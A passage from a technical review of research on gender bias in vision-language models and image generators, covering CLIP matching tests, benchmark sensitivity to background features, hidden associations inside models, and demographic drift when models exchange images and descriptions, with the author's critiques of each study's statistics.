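The slope of a line fitted to the seven values of $z_k$ measures how sensitive the label is to gender. A service that ignored the face's gender would have a slope of zero. Labels such as "nurse" and "scientist" shifted in line with the real gender gaps in those occupations. Since the rest of the picture was the same, the services must have been responding to something in the face.

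In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities. They then generated artificial faces and gradually added or removed makeup, a beard or signs of age. For some faces, the classifier switched between "smiling" and "not smiling" although the mouth looked nearly identical. Random instability is unlikely to explain this, because 98% of the faces they generated in between pairs of smiling faces were also classed as smiling.

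The classifier's errors on real photographs resemble case A of the 400 faces. Its accuracy was similar for women (90.0%) and men (88.4%), but the kinds of errors differed. It labeled 16.5% of unsmiling women and 11.9% of unsmiling men as smiling, and it missed 5.0% of women's smiles and 11.2% of men's. It also labeled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without. Makeup could therefore be one of the proxy cues behind the gender difference, though these error rates alone can't establish that.

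Denton and colleagues chose not to edit gender directly, and their reasons also apply to the work of Joo and Kärkkäinen. An editing network learns what "male" looks like from labelled photographs, in this case of celebrities, so it changes whatever features happen to go with that label in those photographs. Denton and colleagues argue that presenting this as a change of gender reinforces narrow ideas of how men and women look. Editing one visible feature also has a practical advantage, since a developer who learns that a classifier responds to makeup knows what to fix. In their own edits, however, adding makeup often changed the hair too, because the two go together in the photographs, and only the researchers themselves had checked that the mouths stayed the same.

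### What missing labels do to an audit

Removing gender labels from a dataset also makes the association harder to find. Cramér's V, differences in recall and the 2017 amplification score can't be calculated without them. Measuring leakage requires them too, because the attacker has to learn from examples with known gender. If a developer leaves the labels out for the sake of fairness, the model can still learn the link, but the developer no longer has a way to measure it. Meister and colleagues instead recommend that developers keep track of gender and compare a model's results across groups.

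An auditor can use perceived gender instead, though this introduces errors, but gender labels alone may not be enough. In the cooking example, they would show that the model labels 90 women and 50 men as cooking, but without a label for children the auditor could not see why. Some measures would not detect even the skew. When Tokas and colleagues tested models trained on balanced versions of MS-COCO and imSitu, both the 2017 score and Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure gave zero for every model, because both are based on the imbalance in the training labels, and these datasets had none.

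## What do vision-language models link to men and women?

Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, and the text often mentions gender. A caption like "a woman cooking dinner" mentions both an activity and a gender, so a model can learn to link the two without anyone adding a gender label. Researchers look for such links in the image-text matching scores of models like CLIP and in the written answers of models like LLaVA.

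### Matching scores

A simple test is to check whether a phrase about an activity matches men's faces better than women's. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, ran this test on four versions of CLIP. They used 220 photographs cropped to the face, half of them of people who looked male and half of people who looked female. They give the number of phrases as 150 in the abstract, though a table lists 320, including "driving a car" and "childcare provider". For a phrase $s$, the score is

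$$B(s) = \overline{\cos}(s, \text{men's faces}) - \overline{\cos}(s, \text{women's faces})$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the phrase's average cosine similarity (CLIP's usual matching score) with the faces in a group. A positive score means that the phrase is closer, on average, to the men's faces.

Any two groups of 110 faces will differ a little by chance. To find out how much, Konavoor and colleagues pooled the faces, split them at random into two groups and recalculated the scores. The average size of the scores was 1.84 to 2.00 times as large when the faces were split by gender as when they were split at random. So the models relate these phrases differently to men's and women's faces, but this control can't show that the differences follow stereotypes. The ratio would also be above 1 if, for example, the men's photographs were sharper and matched every phrase slightly better.

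The evidence is contradictory about which activities models link to men and which to women. The individual phrases closest to men's faces include "firefighter" and "carpenter", and those closest to women's include "nurse" and "caregiver". But in the averages by category, domestic labour has the strongest link to men (+1.18) and technical labour the strongest link to women (−0.90). Five of the six category averages fall outside their own confidence intervals. A difference of 1.18 is also implausible for ordinary cosine similarities. These can't exceed 1, so the average for women's faces would have to be negative. These numbers support little more than the existence of some difference.

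### Two people in one picture

When a picture shows only one person, a model can choose between "a man is repairing" and "a woman is repairing" by recognising gender, without working out who is doing the repairing. Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues made the task harder in *GABInsight* (2024). They used the image generator DALL-E 3 to create about 5,500 pictures of a man or a woman doing something, either alone or with a person of the other gender present. They chose activities that stereotypes or web captions link to one gender. Each model had to choose between two captions that differed only in who was doing the activity and who was just "in the scene", so guessing would be right half the time.

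With one person in the picture, the 12 models averaged about 80% accuracy, whether or not that person had the expected gender for the activity. With two people, accuracy was above 60% when the person of the expected gender was doing the activity and below 50% when the other person was, an average difference of 13.2 percentage points.

Abdollahi and colleagues also report a drop of 33.2 points when someone of the expected gender joins a person doing an unexpected activity. Much of that drop must come from the task being harder with two people, so the 13.2 points are a better estimate of the stereotype's effect. Average accuracy over both kinds of two-person picture was only about 55%, which means the models could barely identify who was doing what. As with the unclear pictures of people cooking, the models give the more expected answer when they can't make use of the evidence.

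The link also appears in text alone. Abdollahi and colleagues compared the text vector for a sentence about "a person" doing an activity with the vectors for the same sentence about a man and about a woman. For stereotyped activities, the neutral sentence was closer to the sentence about the expected gender in 59% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In another test, the models had to choose the picture that matched a caption, and they were right about 50% of the time whether or not the performer's gender fit the stereotype.

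Abdollahi and colleagues conclude from these results that the bias comes mainly from the network that processes text. The text result supports this conclusion, but the picture-choosing test is weak evidence that the image network is unbiased. Both pictures in each pair showed a man, a woman and the same activity, so an image network that linked the activity to men could still have scored both pictures nearly the same.

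### How much of a bias score is about gender?

Most tests use real photographs, which contain details that correlate with gender. A model that answers differently for men and women might be responding to a kitchen or a tie rather than the person's gender. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues investigate this problem in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), the main criticism of this research.

They first applied Meister and colleagues' method, which guesses gender from one feature at a time, to four widely used collections of test pictures. With equal numbers of men and women, guesses based on a list of the objects in the picture were correct 71% to 81% of the time. Guesses based on the background alone were correct 58% to 66% of the time, those based on colours 56% to 68%, and those based on lighting 50% to 60%.

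They then altered these features and confirmed with human viewers that the person's apparent gender had not changed. They shifted the hues, changed the brightness, blurred the background, or blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects. If a bias score measures only a model's response to gender, these changes should have little effect on it.

For models that write answers, they asked questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and calculated the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women:

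$$\text{YGap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{woman})$$

For CLIP and similar models, they searched a balanced set of pictures with phrases such as "a photo of a doctor" and looked at the 1,000 best matches. If $\phi_g$ is the share of these matches that show gender $g$, the score is

$$\text{MaxSkew} = \max_g \ln \frac{\phi_g}{1/2}$$

If 700 of the 1,000 pictures show men, for instance, the score is $\ln 1.4$, or about 0.34. For either score $M$, the sensitivity to a change is the percentage by which the score moves:

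$$\Delta = 100 \times \left|\frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{changed}}}{M_{\text{original}}}\right|$$

Blacking out 10% of the objects moved the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that writes answers, by an average of 20.1%, and the score of a small version of CLIP by 16.6%. Slightly blurring the backgrounds in one collection moved LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166%. Changes in lighting, the feature least related to gender, usually moved scores by less than 10%. The ranking of models also changed. When objects were missing from the images in one collection, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased to the second most biased of the models that write answers.

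Even the largest percentage changes can be small in absolute terms. Hirota and colleagues left out cases where the original gap was below half a percentage point, but a one-point gap that changes by 166% has moved by less than two points. A change above 100% means the gap either reversed or more than doubled, and $\Delta$ doesn't distinguish between the two. The features most closely related to gender tended to have the largest effects, but the correlation was only 0.31 for models that write answers and 0.54 for CLIP-style models. Some of the change may come from black patches making a picture harder to interpret.

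Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests measure responses to these other features "rather than actual gender bias". That goes a little too far, because women pictured in kitchens still receive different answers even if the model is reacting to the kitchen. The experiment does undermine any claim that the model is reacting to the person's gender itself, or that a score from one set of pictures will hold for another. It also makes small differences between models nearly meaningless.

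Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test free of such features, so they recommend publishing each bias score with its sensitivity. In their example, a model with a bias score of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias score of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. They also suggest a combined score, $\text{bias} \times (1 + \alpha\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the sensitivity and $\alpha$ is the weight given to it. With $\Delta$ written as a fraction, the more stable model in their example gets the lower combined score only if $\alpha$ is greater than 2. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids the need to choose a weight.

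The two-person pictures in GABInsight partly avoid the problem because the model compares two captions for the same picture, so the background is the same for both. But objects or clothing could still favour one caption, and the pictures come from a generator with its own associations.

### Can neutral answers hide an association?

Developers train many current models to avoid guessing people's gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tests whether models still link occupations to gender when their answers look neutral. The researchers generated over 800 pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with faces hidden or missing, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. They showed the pictures to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

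When the prompt was "Describe what this person is doing", three of the models almost always left gender out, for instance by writing "the person". The fourth, LLaVA, mentioned gender more often, usually male. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then asked the models, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" For each occupation, the table gives the percentage of pictures for which each model guessed "male" and the percentage of US workers who are women.

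| Occupation | Women among workers | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chef | 26.4% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66.0% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
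| Waiter | 69.8% | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The models labelled 88% to 97% of hairdressers "male", although labour statistics show that most hairdressers are women. The mechanism differs from the one behind the 2017 result for cooking, where the model exaggerated the link to whichever gender was more common for the activity. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compare the models' behaviour with people's tendency to imagine a generic person as a man. In one case, they prompted Qwen2-VL to give its reasoning about a picture of a florist, and it labelled the florist "male" even though its reasoning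 included the typical association of flower shops with women.

The occupation clearly affects the guesses too, since the models guessed "male" for every firefighter but for few of the makeup artists. But the guesses don't follow stereotypes closely. All four models guessed "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers, which suggests that details of the pictures also influenced the guesses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which generated the pictures, may have given some of the faceless figures a man's build, which an annotator could miss. "Male" would be a reasonable answer for those figures. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs and got similar results, but only for construction workers and nurses.

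The pictures show these occupations through activities, but stereotypes about an occupation can differ from those about the activity. Models trained on imSitu linked cooking to women, while all four models here guessed that every chef was a man. A test of what a model links with cooking therefore has to specify whether the person is in a restaurant or at home.

### Reading the image patches

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for gender associations inside the models. A model like LLaVA divides a picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the same layers as the words of the prompt, and each layer changes them. The researchers' measure, LALS, scores how strongly each patch is associated with gendered words at each layer.

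They started with 21 female words, such as "woman" and "mother", and 21 male ones. At a given layer, they used an existing technique called LatentLens to convert a patch's numbers into a form comparable with the model's representations of words. They then found the 20 gendered words closest to the patch. With $g_i = +1$ for a female word and $-1$ for a male word, the score for patch $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

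$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}_k} g_i, \qquad k = 20$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of closest words. If 15 of them are female and 5 are male, the score is $+0.5$. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

The measure passed some checks. It stayed near zero for a picture of an empty kitchen. When the researchers added a man and a woman to the scene, the patches covering the man scored as more male and those covering the woman as more female. Shuffling the words' gender labels removed 98% of the signal.

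For the ambiguous pictures, the layers showed three patterns:

- For firefighters, construction workers and other occupations where both the patches and the guesses were male, the male signal lasted through to the final layer and often grew.
- For nurses and makeup artists, the patches leaned female from the early layers. The signal peaked in the middle layers or somewhat later, then weakened, but it was still female at the end.
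- For florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers, the patches leaned female in the middle layers, but the signal collapsed towards the end and sometimes became male. The models mostly guessed "male" for these occupations.

No occupation had both patches that leaned male and guesses that were mostly female. The female signal faded least in LLaVA, where it shrank towards zero without becoming male.

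Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked for the source of this pattern in Qwen2-VL. A version that had not been trained to follow instructions showed a milder form of the pattern, so this training seems to strengthen the fading but not to create it. When the researchers gave the model only the name of an occupation, with no picture, the female signal grew towards the final layers. The fading therefore seems specific to how the model handles pictures.

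The researchers describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses the female signal before the model answers, but the measurements don't fully establish this. In these models, the answer comes from the end of the text, which can draw on the image patches at every layer. Information about gender could therefore have passed to the text before it fades from the patches. LatentLens also affects every LALS score, and the researchers haven't tested how much the patterns depend on it.

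An experiment that changed the patches directly provides stronger evidence that Qwen2-VL uses the gender information in them. At layer 16, the researchers removed the part of each patch's numbers that distinguished female words from male ones. The share of "female" guesses fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 45% to 30% for pilots. In the opposite test, adding a direction taken from pictures of women changed "male" guesses to "female", while adding a random direction of the same size didn't. The removal test had only 20 pictures per occupation, so the change for pilots amounts to three pictures.

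Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared LALS with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers for 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible. The probe recognised gender in such pictures with up to 97% accuracy. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with LALS, so each measure accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the other. The researchers expected some disagreement, because they had trained the probe on visible signs of gender that the ambiguous pictures lack. Still, two measures meant to detect the same association often give different results for the same picture, and nobody knows which is right.

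Clothing colour had a large effect on LALS. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the male signal, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female signal of nurses in blue. Nothing else in the pictures changed, so the model must have been responding to the colour. Hirota and colleagues warn about this kind of influence, though here the researchers changed the colour deliberately to measure its effect.

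Neutral wording can therefore hide an association, at least in these four models. Whether that matters depends on how someone uses the model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues are more concerned about search, ranking and screening systems that use a model's internal numbers instead of its carefully worded answers. They don't expect users to insist that a model guess the gender of a worker whose face isn't visible.

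### Examples in the prompt

The examples in a prompt, as well as its wording, can bring out an association. Users often include a few solved examples to show a model what they want, which researchers call in-context learning. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, gave six open models up to eight example pictures with answers. The examples showed only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection. The researchers then compared the models' error rates on new pictures of men and women.

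The models made few mistakes about gender when they wrote captions without being given examples. On pictures from MS-COCO, the error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points in every model. This gap is far smaller than the one Burns and colleagues found in 2018, but Xiang and colleagues used only pictures of one person whose gender was clear, and counted captions that left gender out as correct.

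The gaps were much larger when the models were shown pictures of two people and had to choose between "his" and "her" in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her patient". MiniCPM's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5's was 36 points higher for men. The models had also looked much less balanced with the faceless workers when they couldn't avoid gender.

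Examples of one gender mainly increased errors about the other. After eight examples of men, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women in the two-person pictures, compared with 9.7% after eight examples of women. Captions changed in the same direction but only slightly, by at most about 1.5 points for errors about women on MS-COCO. Answers to general questions about pictures hardly changed.

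A likely explanation is that the models partly copy their examples. After eight examples with "his", "his" becomes a more likely next word, whatever the new picture shows. This would explain why the effect is strongest for pronouns and absent when the answer doesn't require a gendered word. These results provide little evidence about stereotypes of particular activities, since the error rates cover all the pictures together.

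Choosing examples that resemble the new picture didn't help, because the collection they came from contained twice as many men as women. Replacing the example photographs with generated ones reduced the gender gap in three of the four models tested, but only slightly; the largest drop was from 2.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The usual measures of caption quality stayed nearly the same when the gap changed, so a developer who checked only quality wouldn't notice the change.

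### Which layers affect the answer?

If researchers could find the part of a model that produces an association, they might be able to repair it there. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, tested this idea on eight open models. They asked each model whether a photograph showed, for example, a female nurse, first using the person's annotated gender and then the opposite one. The total effect of the gender word is the change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" between the two questions.

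They then asked the question with the wrong gender again, but partly replaced one layer's activations, the numbers that the layer computes. If $A_0$ are the activations for the question with the right gender and $A_1$ those for the wrong one, the layer received

$$A = \alpha A_0 + (1-\alpha) A_1$$

usually with $\alpha = 0.4$. A layer matters more by this measure if the replacement moves the answer further.

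The layers that process language had the greatest influence, especially the later ones. In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the effect of the replacement was 33% of the total effect at the first language layer and 65% at the last. Each percentage comes from a separate experiment, so they don't add up to 100 across layers. In InstructBLIP, however, the image layers mattered more than the language layers when the question didn't name an occupation, and had almost no effect when it did.

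The figures of about 34% to 35% for LLaVA's image layers are puzzling. LLaVA's image network receives only the picture, not the question, so its activations should be the same whichever gender the question names, and replacing them should change nothing.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the most influential layers were the best places to intervene. They weakened part of one layer at a time in LLaVA-1.5 and measured the change in a bias score. Across six layers, they report a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's influence and that change, and weakening the second most influential layer had almost no effect on the score. They warn that some of the changes may come from damage to the model's vision rather than reduced bias.

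The same caution applies to the experiment on Qwen2-VL. Removing a gender direction at one layer showed that the information there affected the guesses, but not that the layer would be a good place for a repair. For nurses, the removal made the guesses more male, which is not clearly an improvement.

### What about the newest models?

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, because researchers can run them cheaply and inspect their internal numbers. The closest thing to a test of leading commercial models is a small experiment in *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main benchmark places generated pictures of two people side by side, covers 75 activities, and varies age and race as well as gender. Models answer questions such as who is better at cooking or whom to hire as a cook.

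Raj and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 100 of these pairs, all showing people cooking. The preferences they describe in the models mostly concern nationality, health, appearance and occupation, and they don't report a comparison of men and women. The 100 pairs also cover so many kinds of people that each kind can have appeared only a few times.

Researchers have tested newer models more thoroughly on text. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, short phrases written in the style of a child, such as one about a favourite doll and another about a Superman figure. They asked each model to imagine the writer and give the writer's name, age and gender.

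The scores measure how far the answers were from the stereotype, where 0 means the model always gave the stereotyped gender and 1 means it always gave the opposite. Averaged over both kinds of phrase, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.27, so all of them mostly followed the stereotypes. Three of the 20 phrases of each kind stated the writer's gender, which probably lowers the scores a little. The prompt required the models to give a gender, so the test can't show whether they would have mentioned one unasked.

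Qwen3.6 attributed every masculine phrase to a boy but did not always attribute feminine phrases to a girl, while Mistral Small 4 departed from the stereotype more often for masculine phrases than for feminine ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant difference between the two types of phrase. Because models varied this much on the same text, results from small open models are a poor basis for predicting how a leading model will respond to pictures. No published test appears to have measured which activities in pictures the strongest current models link to men and which to women.

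## What happens when models exchange images and descriptions?

Developers increasingly connect models so that one model's output becomes another's input. For example, a vision-language model might describe a photograph, and an image generator might draw a new picture from the description. Dogan and colleagues tested whether this exchange changes who appears in the pictures. The people in the new pictures were generally younger than those in the photographs, and more of them were women. Such a change in the mix of perceived genders, ages or races is called demographic drift.

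### One exchange, step by step

The experiment started with two collections of photographs. RAF-DB contains close-ups of faces, each labelled with one of seven emotions. PHASE contains whole scenes from the web. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues created it by having three annotators judge each person's age, gender, skin tone, ethnicity, emotion and activity (*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, 2023).

LLaVA described each photograph in a few dozen words, with instructions to focus only on the person's activity or emotion. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new picture from the description alone. LLaVA then answered multiple-choice questions about the gender, age and ethnicity of the person in the new picture. Dogan and colleagues compared its answers with the dataset's labels for the original photograph.

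Most of the descriptions used neutral words such as "person" or "they", and few mentioned age or ethnicity. A photograph of a laughing 60-year-old man could therefore reach the generator as a person with a broad smile, and the generator has to supply the age and gender. If $d$ is a description, women's share of the new pictures is

$$P(\text{woman after}) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(\text{woman} \mid d)$$

The original photographs affect this share only through the descriptions. If the descriptions contained no clues to gender, photographs of men and women would be equally likely to lead to a picture of a woman, and the result would depend only on what the generator tends to draw for each activity or emotion.

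### How the gender mix changed

The largest change among the activities was in dance and music, where women's share rose from 22.8% to 66.2%. For happy faces in RAF-DB, it rose from 59.1% to 92.0%. The paper's text repeats those two figures for happy scenes in PHASE, but its counts work out to 50.4% before the exchange (3,465 women among 6,880 people) and 77.2% after it (5,332 among 6,905).

The totals don't show how many individual pictures changed gender, but this can be worked out from Cohen's κ, which the paper also reports. It measures how often two sets of labels agree, compared with chance. If $w$ and $w'$ are women's shares before and after, the labels would agree by chance in a share $p_e$ of the pictures, and the actual agreement $p_o$ follows from κ:

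$$p_e = ww' + (1-w)(1-w'), \qquad p_o = p_e + \kappa(1-p_e)$$

For dance and music, $p_e$ is 0.41 and κ is 0.14, so $p_o$ is about 0.50 and gender changed in about half of the pictures. Women's share rose by 43.4 points, so about 46.9% of the pictures must have changed from a man to a woman and 3.5% from a woman to a man. Men were 77.2% of the people in the photographs, so 61% of them became women. The table gives the same calculation for four categories in PHASE.

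| Photographs in PHASE | Women before | Women after | Men who became women | Women who became men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and music | 22.8% | 66.2% | 61% | 15% |
| Happy | 50.4% | 77.2% | 68% | 14% |
| Angry | 14.5% | 57.4% | 52% | 9% |
| Sports | 9.3% | 19.9% | 16% | 44% |

Dogan and colleagues point out that the increase in women for sports goes against the stereotype that links sports with men. But the last two columns show that 44% of the women playing sport became men, while 16% of the men became women. Women's share rose only because the photographs showed almost ten men for every woman, so more men became women than women became men. The new pictures were still 80% male, so the link between sports and men weakened but didn't reverse.

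Annotators labelled gender in the original photographs and LLaVA labelled it in the new pictures, so part of any drift could come from LLaVA judging gender differently. This can't plausibly explain the result for dance and music, because LLaVA would have had to label 56% of the men in the new pictures as women. LLaVA also tends to guess "male" for ambiguous figures, which would hide some of the drift. For sports, mislabelling about 12% of the men would be enough to explain the result. The study didn't ask LLaVA the same questions about the original photographs. Doing so would have shown how much its labels differ from the annotators'.

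### Does the drift follow stereotypes?

Women's share rose more among angry people than among happy people in both datasets, which suggests that the drift did not come mainly from a stereotype linking women with happiness. Among the RAF-DB faces that the study used to measure recognition, women's share of angry faces rose from 34% to 84%.

Neutral scenes also drifted more than happy ones. The paper doesn't state the size of this change in its text, but it can be derived from a similarity score called the weighted Jaccard index. When only two groups are involved and the share of one changes by $\delta$, the index is

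$$J = \frac{1-\delta}{1+\delta}$$

For neutral scenes in PHASE, $J$ is 0.51, so women's share rose by about 32 points, compared with 27 points for happy scenes. The exchange seems to have raised women's share for nearly every emotion, whether or not a stereotype links that emotion with women.

The gender difference between happy and angry people shrank. Cramér's V between emotion and gender, calculated from the counts for these two emotions, fell from 0.13 to 0.08 in PHASE and from 0.19 to 0.13 in RAF-DB. The RAF-DB result depends somewhat on the measure, because women's shares were close to 100% after the exchange. The odds that a happy face was a woman's stayed at about three times the odds for an angry face. The exchange mostly made women overrepresented across emotions, which is representational bias, and did not clearly strengthen the link between happiness and women relative to anger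 in either dataset.

Dogan and colleagues instead connect the drift to the stereotype that women are more emotional. That stereotype could explain why women's share rose for both happiness and anger, but it's harder to reconcile with the large increase for neutral scenes.

The results for anger are also uncertain because LLaVA labelled only 38% of the angry people in the original PHASE photographs as angry. The descriptions of the others may not have mentioned anger, and the generator would then have drawn people who weren't angry. This problem is smaller in RAF-DB, where LLaVA recognised about 65% of the angry faces both before and after the exchange.

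A more direct test is to ask a generator for an angry person without starting from a photograph. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) did this with eight image generators, including a smaller version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. With each model, they generated 1,000 portraits of "a person" with no emotion specified, then 1,000 for each of six emotions. Adding any of the four negative emotions (sadness, anger, fear and disgust) increased the share of men.

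The two studies use different baselines, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the drift towards angry women. Wei and colleagues compared angry faces with faces the same generator drew from prompts that contained no emotion, while Dogan and colleagues compared them with real photographs. A generator that draws mostly women can draw fewer of them when prompted for anger and still draw more than the photographs contained. The results after the exchange fit this explanation, since women's share was 20 percentage points lower for angry people than for happy people in PHASE and 10 points lower in RAF-DB.

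### The generator's default person

The default gender differs between generators. Garcia and colleagues gave captions from the PHASE photographs to an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and examined 100 of the resulting images by hand. When a caption used neutral words such as "person" or "student", 47.4% of the people in the images were men and 35.5% were women. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave each of two recent commercial generators four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women, while GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men.

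A developer could therefore change the direction of a drift by replacing the generator. The direction also depends on the starting mix. A generator that draws men 57% of the time, roughly the share for Stable Diffusion 1.4 when unclear cases are excluded, would raise the share of women in a collection that is 91% men, as the sports photographs are. This is another reason not to interpret the increase for sports as a reversal of the stereotype.

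The activity also affects the default. After one exchange, the same generator produced 66% women for dance and music but 20% for sports. Some of this difference probably comes from gender information left in the descriptions, because photographs of women playing sport still led to pictures of women much more often than photographs of men playing sport did. Gender-neutral words may also affect the gender of the person generated. For example, "joyful" and "warm smile" may have appeared more often in captions for pictures of women in the generator's training data.

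### Younger, and usually whiter

Age drifted more consistently than gender. In PHASE, young people's share rose from 20.0% to 65.1% in happy scenes and from 33.1% to 85.8% in dance and music. In RAF-DB, the share of people aged 40 or over among happy faces fell from 25.0% to 7.9%. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that people aged 20 to 39 made up over 80% of the faces from six of their eight generators.

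The PHASE figures probably exaggerate the change because the photographs and the generated pictures were sorted into different age groups. The annotators labelled ages 15 to 29 "young adult" and 30 to 64 "adult", while LLaVA's nearest options were 20 to 39 and 40 to 69. If the study matched these groups in order, a 35-year-old would count as an adult in the photograph and as young in the new picture, even if the generator reproduced the person perfectly. The annotators also found age hard to judge. All three agreed on it for only 49% of the people in PHASE's training set, compared with 93% for gender. RAF-DB uses the same age groups as the questions to LLaVA, so its results are better evidence that the drift is real.

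The clearest change in race was in RAF-DB, where Asian people almost disappeared. Their share fell from 16.4% to 0.7% for happiness and from 18.1% to 0.4% for sadness. White people's share rose from 86.0% to 98.2% for surprise and from 84.2% to 98.8% for disgust. The race of the person in the new picture was almost unrelated to that of the person in the photograph (κ for race was between −0.02 and 0.04 across the seven emotions), so the descriptions evidently passed on almost no information about race.

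The generator also raised Black people's share of happy faces from 8.2% to 19.7% and their share of angry faces from 4.7% to 7.3%. Dogan and colleagues link the increase among angry faces, together with the increase in women, to the stereotype of the angry Black woman, but this is unconvincing because Black people's share rose more among happy faces. LLaVA could choose only from "Caucasian", "African-American" and "Asian", so it may have labelled some people of other backgrounds as African-American.

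Skin tone changed less in PHASE. The new pictures of work had more lighter-skinned people, and those of dance and music had more darker-skinned people. These results are harder to interpret because the annotators labelled skin tone while LLaVA chose an ethnicity, and the study doesn't explain how one was converted into the other.

### Associations and accuracy can change in different directions

Dogan and colleagues also measured how often LLaVA's label for an activity or emotion matched the dataset's. They did the same for the new pictures, using the original photograph's label as the correct answer. The gap below is women's success rate minus men's (a difference in recall), which the paper calls "demographic parity". The women's shares come from the same counts.

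| Pictures | Women's share | Success for women | Success for men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy (PHASE), before | 50.4% | 87.6% | 76.6% | +11.0 |
| Happy (PHASE), after | 77.2% | 81.2% | 76.4% | +4.9 |
| Sports (PHASE), before | 9.3% | 66.7% | 70.7% | −4.0 |
| Sports (PHASE), after | 19.9% | 75.7% | 84.1% | −8.4 |
| Happy (RAF-DB), before | 61.2% | 84.7% | 82.7% | +1.9 |
| Happy (RAF-DB), after | 94.5% | 53.4% | 46.8% | +6.5 |
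| Angry (PHASE), before | 14.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | −8.2 |
| Angry (PHASE), after | 57.4% | 36.0% | 37.9% | −1.9 |
| Angry (RAF-DB), before | 33.9% | 60.9% | 67.8% | −6.9 |
| Angry (RAF-DB), after | 84.4% | 63.6% | 71.0% | −7.4 |
| Caring (PHASE), before | 49.2% | 32.3% | 43.8% | −11.5 |
| Caring (PHASE), after | 57.8% | 70.3% | 48.1% | +22.1 |

For happy scenes in PHASE, the pictures shifted strongly towards showing women, and the accuracy gap between women and men shrank by more than half. The gap shrank because LLaVA became worse at recognising happiness in women, while its accuracy for men hardly changed. An audit that tracked only the gap would have reported this as an improvement.

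For sports, the mix of men and women became somewhat more even, while the gender gap in recognition doubled. LLaVA recognised sports more often in the new pictures for both genders, but it improved more for men. Dogan and colleagues suggest that the new pictures may show more stereotypical sports scenes, which are easier to recognise and mostly show men.

The evidence is stronger for the change in happy scenes than for the change in sports. The study's statistical model has separate terms for gender and the exchange but none for their combination, so it can't test whether the gap changed. A rough calculation from the counts, treating the pictures as independent, gives a change of 6.1 points for happy scenes, with a standard error of 1.5. The change for sports is 4.4 points with a standard error of 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. So could the wider gap for happy faces in RAF-DB,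 where only 252 of the new pictures showed men. The caring results come from just 63 photographs, and the PHASE anger results from 242.

The two groups also don't contain the same cases before and after. Many of the women in the new pictures were men in the original photographs, so the new success rate for women measures LLaVA on a different set of scenes. A better comparison would have the generator draw the same description once with a man and once with a woman, then compare LLaVA's labels for the two pictures.

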